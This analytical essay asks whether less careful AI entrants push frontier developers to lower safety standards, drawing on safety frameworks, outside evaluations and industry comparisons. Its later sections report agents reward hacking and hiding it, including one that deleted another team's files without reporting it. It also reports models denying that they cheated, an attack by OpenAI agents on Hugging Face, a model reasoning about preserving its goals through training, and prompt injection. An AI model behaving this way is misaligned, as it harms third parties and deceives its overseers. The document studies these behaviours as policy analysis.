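| Industry | Who bears the harm? | Can buyers observe safety? | Does a regulator set a minimum? | Did the entrant have a reputation to protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Investors, who do not pay for the rating | Rated companies see their grade at once; its accuracy emerges years later | Official recognition of agencies, but no required accuracy | Yes, Fitch was smaller but long established |
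| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Drivers can see leniency, and want it | Yes, with imperfect enforcement | Little, and most new stations closed within two years |
| New airlines | Mainly passengers and crew | Hardly, because crashes are rare | Yes, with inspections of uneven quality | Usually little |
| Cars | Mainly occupants, in the crashes tested | Yes, once ratings appeared | Yes, and ratings go beyond it | No entrant; established brands competed |
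| Frontier AI | Customers for everyday errors, outsiders for misuse and disasters | Reliability partly, protection against disasters hardly | Recent laws, still limited | Anthropic does; a low-safety entrant may not |

Competition was associated with lower quality in credit ratings and emissions testing, where leniency benefited the paying customer but harmed other people. Established airlines did not lower their safety to match riskier new competitors, probably because the law limited how far any airline could cut it. Car safety improved most visibly where a published test measured a danger to the buyer.

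Four industries are too few to separate these causes, and they differ in many other ways. A broader study, *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, was more favourable to competition. It found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates, and that misconduct significantly hurt a company's later sales performance only when the company faced such pressure. Careless companies can evidently lose out under competition when customers or staff learn of the carelessness and object to it.

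A single AI model raises several of these problems at once. For everyday reliability, a business customer is much like a car buyer with access to crash ratings, so a more reliable entrant should put pressure on its rivals. Refusals are closer to emissions tests. A user whose harmless biology question is refused will prefer a more permissive model, and so will someone who wants to make a pathogen. Both reward the company that refuses less, while the risk falls on other people.

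Credit ratings and emissions tests also resemble the outside testing of AI models. An AI developer that can choose and pay its own evaluator has the same reason to look for a lenient one as a company seeking a high credit rating. More evaluators could then lead to less strict judgments, unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluators or checked their work.

The entrant's own reputation seems to matter less than the other three conditions. Fitch had a reputation to protect, but the incumbents' ratings still became less accurate as it grew.

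### When accident records arrive too late

The comparison with AI is weakest for disasters that are rare, very large and shared. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% for the careful developer and 60% for the careless one, so ten clean years would give a buyer only weak evidence about which kind of developer it was dealing with.

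Even with millions of flights a year to study, researchers disagreed about whether new airlines were more dangerous. GAO learned more from 2,879 incidents than from 201 accidents. AI developers and regulators could also record near misses, such as a safeguard failure that harmed no one. But these records are useful only if small failures share some causes with large ones and companies report them. GAO warned that even the FAA's incident data might be incomplete.

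Customers are also less able to punish a company for a disaster that harms its competitors too. A plane crash kills the people on one aircraft, and the airline loses some business while its competitors carry on flying. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that ruined every developer, customers would have no safer company to move to. Savage could estimate that riskier new airlines caused about one extra death a year because each accident was limited. A low-safety AI entrant might cause no visible harm for years and then cause an enormous amount.

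Crash tests are therefore a better example to follow than accident records, since they expose a dangerous design before anyone dies in it. People trust them because long comparison with real crashes confirmed that cars with better ratings protect people better. Nobody can confirm a test for catastrophic AI risk this way unless the catastrophes it is meant to prevent happen. An evaluator can still measure whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, or whether skilled people can get around its safeguards. Developers could compete on these results, but they could also prepare for the published test and neglect whatever it leaves out, as some carmakers did with the passenger's side.

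## What companies' published safety rules show

Frontier AI developers have written most of their own safety rules, whereas regulators wrote the rules that kept established airlines safe. Each version of a developer's safety framework is dated, so readers can check who made a promise first, whether rivals followed, and who later weakened a promise because of a competitor.

### How the first frameworks spread

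Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the containment levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required security measures and limits on use. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They include Anthropic's best-known American rivals: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023.

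| Developer and framework | First published | Months after Anthropic | What the developer planned to do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 3 | Not release a model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing one rated "critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 8 | Draw up a response plan, using recommended levels of security and deployment safeguards |
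| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 17 | Keep a "high" risk model in-house, and stop developing a "critical" one |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | Keep the rates of harmful and dishonest answers below set limits |

All four kept Anthropic's basic design, in which a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it and explains what it will do if a model has it. They adopted the promise to pause less fully. Google DeepMind at first recommended safeguards without firmly committing to them. Meta's strictest rule applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available elsewhere probably wouldn't count. xAI's draft covered only future models, not those it was already building. The numerical limits in its final version were usefully precise, but one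 allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half its answers on an honesty test.

### Governments wanted the same documents

Anthropic partly credited the idea behind its safety policy to the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, which was promoting such policies across the industry. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would tighten safeguards as models improved. In October, OpenAI announced that it was working on its own version. It might well have published something that winter without Anthropic's example.

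The timing suggests that Meta and xAI published to meet a government deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and the four in the table, promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February and xAI posted its draft on the 10th. Google DeepMind had published four days before the Seoul summit. If Meta had been responding to customers or job candidates who preferred Anthropic, it could have published at any point in those 17 months, so publishing in the last week before the deadline would be an unlikely coincidence.

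Anthropic may still have made the deadline possible. By the time of the Seoul summit, three leading developers had shown that a company could publish such a framework and stay in business, and governments had an example to copy. The companies agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This closely resembles Anthropic's original promise to pause. This kind of influence works through public oversight, one of the channels Amodei describes.

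Binding law came later. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for complying with its AI Act. One chapter calls for a safety and security framework. xAI signed that chapter and finished its own framework in August, about three months after its own deadline. Meta refused to sign the code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

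The companies in the table first published their frameworks before any of these laws required one, although some may have had the coming rules in mind. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began only a year later. Because of these laws, a large developer is now unlikely to withdraw its framework, whatever Anthropic does. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules. If so, Anthropic may have raised its rivals' standards more through legislation than through the market.

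Lawfare reports that two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The threshold is meant to spare smaller companies, though startups dispute that it spares them much. A low-safety entrant could get close to the frontier before the laws applied to it, a situation that Jagadeesan and colleagues' economic model describes.

California can fine AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives every developer a reason to promise less. Anthropic has dealt with this by publishing a separate document for its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains largely voluntary.

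Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several small breaches from its framework's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and the next version of the framework extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released its first model under that standard. Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, and a developer that publishes less about its compliance may look better only because outsiders see less.

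### Promises that depend on a rival's conduct

As the frameworks spread, developers also added conditions to them. Williams and Freund describe a narrow exception in Anthropic's first RSP for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's AI could help to stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

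When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI added the best-known clause in April 2025. Under it, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

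These clauses make the least careful developer a reference point for the others, like the low-safety entrant in the undercutting example. OpenAI's version has a lower bound, but the other developer determines where that bound lies. The condition about overall risk is also less protective than it looks when several companies rely on it. Suppose a careless entrant raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%, and each incumbent that loosens its safeguards in response adds half a percentage point. Each incumbent can truthfully say it has added little, but five of them together raise the chance to 7.5%.

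The prospect of a careless rival seems to have been enough to prompt these clauses, just as the threat of entry can influence existing firms in a contestable market. Anthropic widened its exception three months before DeepSeek reached the frontier in January 2025. Google DeepMind published its clause only about two weeks after DeepSeek's arrival, so it had probably drafted the wording earlier. The clauses are also plans for a possible situation and don't show that any company has cut its safety measures.

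### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) withdrew what Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Several more specific promises went with it:

- Anthropic had planned stronger security to prevent a foreign state from stealing its models. It now listed this as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it would not necessarily follow alone.
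- It had promised to set out safeguards for two safety levels beyond its current models. It now specified them only for the next level of capability.
- If a model could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It replaced this threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer promised to make the case.

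According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it thought the benefits justified going ahead. These reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic set public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap but said they were not hard commitments.

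An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the new threshold of two years of progress in one year. The appendix does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation among Anthropic's rivals | Anthropic's promise about its own highly capable model |
|---|---|
| None has such a model or will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
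| All those that have one, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety measures, and delay if necessary |
| At least one of them cannot make such an argument | No promise to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two careful rivals all have highly capable models. Anthropic has promised to keep up with its rivals' safety measures in that situation, even if this means waiting. The promise would lapse if a low-safety entrant built a similar model. It would also lapse if the entrant was careful but secretive, because Anthropic requires strong evidence about every competitor.

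Anthropic had tried to lead by example for more than two years, and 11 companies had copied the form of its policy, but it still didn't expect all of them to match its strongest promises. This is evidence that the least careful developer sets the pace, and it comes from the company best known for claiming the opposite. Anthropic also risked its reputation for safety by admitting it. However, the evidence concerns promises about future models and does not show that Anthropic reduced its safety spending to keep up with anyone.

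Competition was one reason for the change, but two other problems would have affected even a developer without competitors. The old rules penalised Anthropic for admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security.

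Anthropic's new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, as Google DeepMind had done a year earlier. Google DeepMind had also added a section on models that might deceive their developers, while Anthropic's framework had no separate category for sabotage by AI systems until 2026. Anthropic may have arrived at both changes independently, but incumbents can also influence a safety-differentiated entrant. The press mostly saw the new policy as a retreat. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presented it as part of a general loosening by AI companies racing to be first.

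### Whether openness can replace a promise to pause

The best defence of the new policy is that the old promise was never as firm as it seemed. Williams and Freund describe three options for a company that cannot put adequate safeguards in place in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise in its written policy but use the exception that applies when rivals are careless, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more information. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, though they at first reacted rather negatively. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

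The trade still gives up a costly signal that information cannot replace. A pause by a leading developer would have signaled that the danger was serious, and it might have led governments to act. A Risk Report that finds an unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway would draw much less attention. The reports also depend largely on Anthropic's own judgment. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and the published text left out information that readers needed to assess the risk.

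One addition could raise the safety standard, because Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor that introduces a significantly better safeguard, if Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. This makes the race to the top a rule, with Anthropic as the follower. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a release while it catches up, and the rule does not cover safeguards that would be expensive to copy.

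Anthropic's later revisions strengthened oversight without restoring the old promise. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has the appendix on competitors.

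Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They also argued that, if no company could solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency laws, which the company had supported, are no longer enough by themselves. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Such a law would replace the promise to pause with a legal duty that also binds careless domestic rivals.

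### Outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026

The spread of frameworks took so long that many other things could have caused it. A later case allows a closer test, because Anthropic's main rival responded within two weeks. In September 2026 Amodei called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would let them work inside the company and see much of what its staff see. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

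Altman's promise is one of the clearest examples of a rival following Anthropic towards a higher safety standard. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise came after the public learned details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that disclosure, OpenAI might have given outsiders access even without Anthropic's pledge, although the pledge probably affected how much access it offered.

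Then the government stepped in. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
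2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the rest.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding, and no Chinese developer signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Government involvement in testing predates the September pledges. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026).

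Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. If those dates are right, the work with METR began before Amodei's pledge. In that case, Anthropic was already trying out the arrangement when it challenged its rivals to adopt it, and the accord cannot explain why the arrangement started.

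OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI may have preferred to credit the White House rather than a competitor. But it also chose to be judged by the easier promise, because it committed under the accord only to an outside auditor or evaluator, which is much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised.

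Its terms were narrower than Altman had suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

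Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking in any depth. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

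The evaluators secured some protection. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but he insisted that it fell short of Altman's promise.

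Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR's staff could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore restricted what the public could learn, even from the company that had proposed the scheme. A safety-minded company may be right to withhold such details, but readers then have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

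METR nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what the company said in August about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Under the old system of self-reporting, outsiders would have had little basis for such a challenge. This is the strongest evidence so far that outside review can partly replace the promise Anthropic dropped, although METR has no power to delay a release.

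Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in credit ratings, where the rated company pays the rater. But a developer still chooses its evaluator and decides whether to invite it back. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like a contract to help the company.

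On 22 November, a week after announcing its evaluators, OpenAI released data on its models' pretraining loss over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text during the first and largest stage of training. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign", though he refers to the data as perplexity, a figure calculated from the loss. Such figures could help outsiders judge how quickly a company's models are improving, which they would need to know to enforce any limit on the pace of development. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had given training information as an example of what it could not share publicly because it was commercially sensitive. If Anthropic now publishes similar figures, OpenAI will have raised Anthropic's standard of disclosure.

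## How less careful developers behave and whether leaders follow them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written rules that may loosen if careless rivals catch up. Reputation is a poor guide to which rivals are careless, but since the summer of 2026, outside testers have published enough results to compare developers by how their models behave.

### Which models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. It cheats when it takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly, or crosses a boundary to get the job done. Developers call this reward hacking. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario in which the user wants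 more room in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so developers cannot train their models on them.

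| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among them | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
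| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google, an incumbent by any definition, has the worst result, and the company best known for safety does not come first. The order at the top is uncertain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of OpenAI's best model or nearly twice the measured figure. But a margin of that size would not close the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

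Models from the same company also differ widely in how often they cheat. Google's range from 8% to 63%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A single model's score is therefore weak evidence about its developer's general standards. Price doesn't reliably explain the differences either. GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper model in its family, and it cheated about as rarely as the flagship. So the fact that Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of fast, cheap models doesn't by itself show that Google saved money on safety there.

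Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's models rank first. The leading developers did worse in a government test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that most did not admit it when asked.

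Cheating is partly a safety problem because it can lead to worse behavior. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But an agent that cheats also fails the customer paying for it. Low cheating rates are a kind of safety that buyers reward, so they don't show how well a developer protects people who aren't its customers.

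Tests of safeguards against misuse address that question more directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models in July and found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held against its attacks. xAI's did not, and here too an established company, Google, had the same result.

Google does much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives Gray Swan's figures for the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates, 2.3% and 2.5%, and Anthropic's were close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia.

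### Grades for the companies

Tests of models leave out much of what a developer does before release. The most thorough attempt to grade the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They worked from public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results.

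| Company | Overall grade and score | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D− | D | F |
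| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F |

No company did well on "existential safety", which covers preparations for losing control of very powerful AI. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and before OpenAI let outside evaluators in.

The index measures openness as well as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more without making any model safer. The institute also wants the grades to create pressure, and its founder, Max Tegmark, has long argued for binding regulation of AI. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a small difference between two companies means little. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest matches the tests fairly well, with Google's misuse safeguards as the main exception.

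The grade changes since December don't fit either claim about entry well. The gap between the leaders and the less careful developers seems to have widened, because OpenAI slipped by one step while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. The gap would be narrowing if careless developers were lowering the leaders' standards to their own. Only Meta improved, though more developers should have if they were following Anthropic's example. However, half a year is a short time, and what a panel counts as a D can change.

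### xAI

By most of these measures xAI is a low-safety developer, and it is close to the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no results on whether xAI's models could speed up AI research, a danger other developers test for. Nothing in xAI's procedures links a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the numerical limits that made its framework look unusually precise are in effect not binding.

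F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, publishes a monthly list that scores models on capability and resistance to attack. In August 2026, it gave Grok 4.5 a capability score of 53.8%, xAI's best so far and about six points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5's security score was 45.2, the lowest on the list, compared with 98.0 for Fable 5. The previous model, Grok 4.3, scored 70.3 on security, so by this measure xAI's newer model was more capable but less secure. Grok 4.3 had scored only 16.3 in July, so the scoring seems unstable and comparisons are safest within a single month.

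FAR.AI says that every weakness it found is of a known kind, and that other developers already use defences they have described publicly. In theory, even a low-safety company could copy these with little investment. But the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year of steady investment, and xAI had not matched them, so publication evidently reduces the investment that safety requires but does not eliminate it.

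xAI has accepted some outside checks, including US government tests before release and those in the White House accord.

### Z.ai

Z.ai, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, ranks above xAI overall because of its grade for current harms, a C− against xAI's F. The reviewers called it more transparent than other Chinese developers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. But it scored lower than xAI on risk assessment and safety frameworks. It has not published a framework, although under its former name, Zhipu, it was one of the 16 companies that promised one in Seoul in 2024.

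According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai's grade mostly reflects Chinese regulation, not the company's own efforts. The reviewers described its habit of leaving the most serious risks to the government as "complete passivity". The source of a safeguard matters for the theory, though it may not matter much to customers or the public, because a legal minimum doesn't depend on what competitors do, and a company that only follows the law will not lead others to raise their standards.

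The gap in capability is small. In July, F5 Labs (2026) put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 51.1%, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2's security score was 46.6, compared with 93.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Apollo Research reported in October that the next version, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its behaviour during training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

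Open weights make Z.ai's choices harder to correct, because people who have downloaded a model can run it without any filter the company adds later. But open release alone does not explain the poor scores. An open model from Nvidia came fifth on F5's August security list, almost level with an Anthropic model, though a different Nvidia model was the easiest to attack in Gray Swan's prompt injection test.

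### Moonshot

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, is harder to classify because the Future of Life Institute does not grade it. In Gray Swan's results, it is among the worse developers for both cheating and prompt injection. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), though the best open models remain some months behind the best closed ones.

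Yet Moonshot weakened its own model to add a safeguard that its customers had little reason to want. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Security professionals use the same skills to test their own systems, and some of them will presumably prefer a model that is better at hacking.

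This is close to the reverse of what a safety premium would produce. Buyers would pay for an agent that strangers cannot hijack, but Moonshot is weak at preventing hijacking. It did accept a loss of performance to reduce harm to third parties. Its stated aim was to limit misuse, which a company might want to do for several reasons, including fear of its own government or of being banned abroad. The method also suits an open model, because restoring skills a model never learned is harder than removing a filter.

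The remaining model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. So a newcomer can make a real sacrifice for safety and still add to the danger by catching up.

### How much of the market they have

A careless developer can set the competitive benchmark only if customers would switch to it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports figures for 20 July 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Chinese developers had about 66% of the activity and American ones 33%. The largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%, so none of xAI, Z.ai and Moonshot can have had more than 19%, even on OpenRouter.

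OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its customers can switch models easily. They therefore fairly represent the buyers in the undercutting example, who compare price, speed and performance. Two thirds of their use went to companies that the Future of Life Institute graded D− or worse or did not grade. A bank with a long contract and its own security checks would behave differently.

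### What OpenAI did after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's arrival is the test with the clearest dates of whether leaders respond to a less careful entrant. In January 2025 DeepSeek, which now has an F in the index, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. About a week later, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

That looks like a leader speeding up because of a low-safety entrant, but the timing of OpenAI's next reasoning model makes this less clear. The company released o3-mini on 31 January, having said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. It conceded more visibly on price, by letting people without a subscription use the model. A lower price reduces revenue that might otherwise fund safety work, but it isn't a cut in safety.

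The evidence of shorter testing is stronger. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed the pressure to release quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Some of that efficiency gain may well be real, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. But part of GPT-4's testing consisted of people looking for unanticipated problems, which is hard to speed up.

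This is probably the closest thing to the behaviour that the first claim predicts, but it doesn't show that careless rivals in particular caused it. In early 2025 OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic, which both test more than DeepSeek does, and a release by either could have had the same effect. If so, the pressure came from close competition, whether or not the rivals were careless.

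OpenAI's testing did not collapse either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, because of its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. Testing can be both shorter and broader, and neither fact shows whether the tests are good enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer therefore has to do more work now to learn as much from testing as it did in 2023.

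### Safeguards that held

In the same year that DeepSeek arrived, several leading companies added safeguards to new models. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies did this after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They added the safeguards even though a rival with few of them was already close behind. The claim that an incumbent must match a careless entrant or lose its customers implies that these companies would have added fewer safeguards than they did, although they might have added more without that rival.

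The results from the summer of 2026 fit this pattern. Grok 4.5 was only about six points behind Claude Fable 5 on F5's measure of capability, but Fable 5 also led on security. In FAR.AI's tests, the safeguards that held belonged to two of the companies with the most to lose from a cheaper, less restrictive rival. FAR.AI also mentions that an unnamed leading lab had recently delayed a launch until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready.

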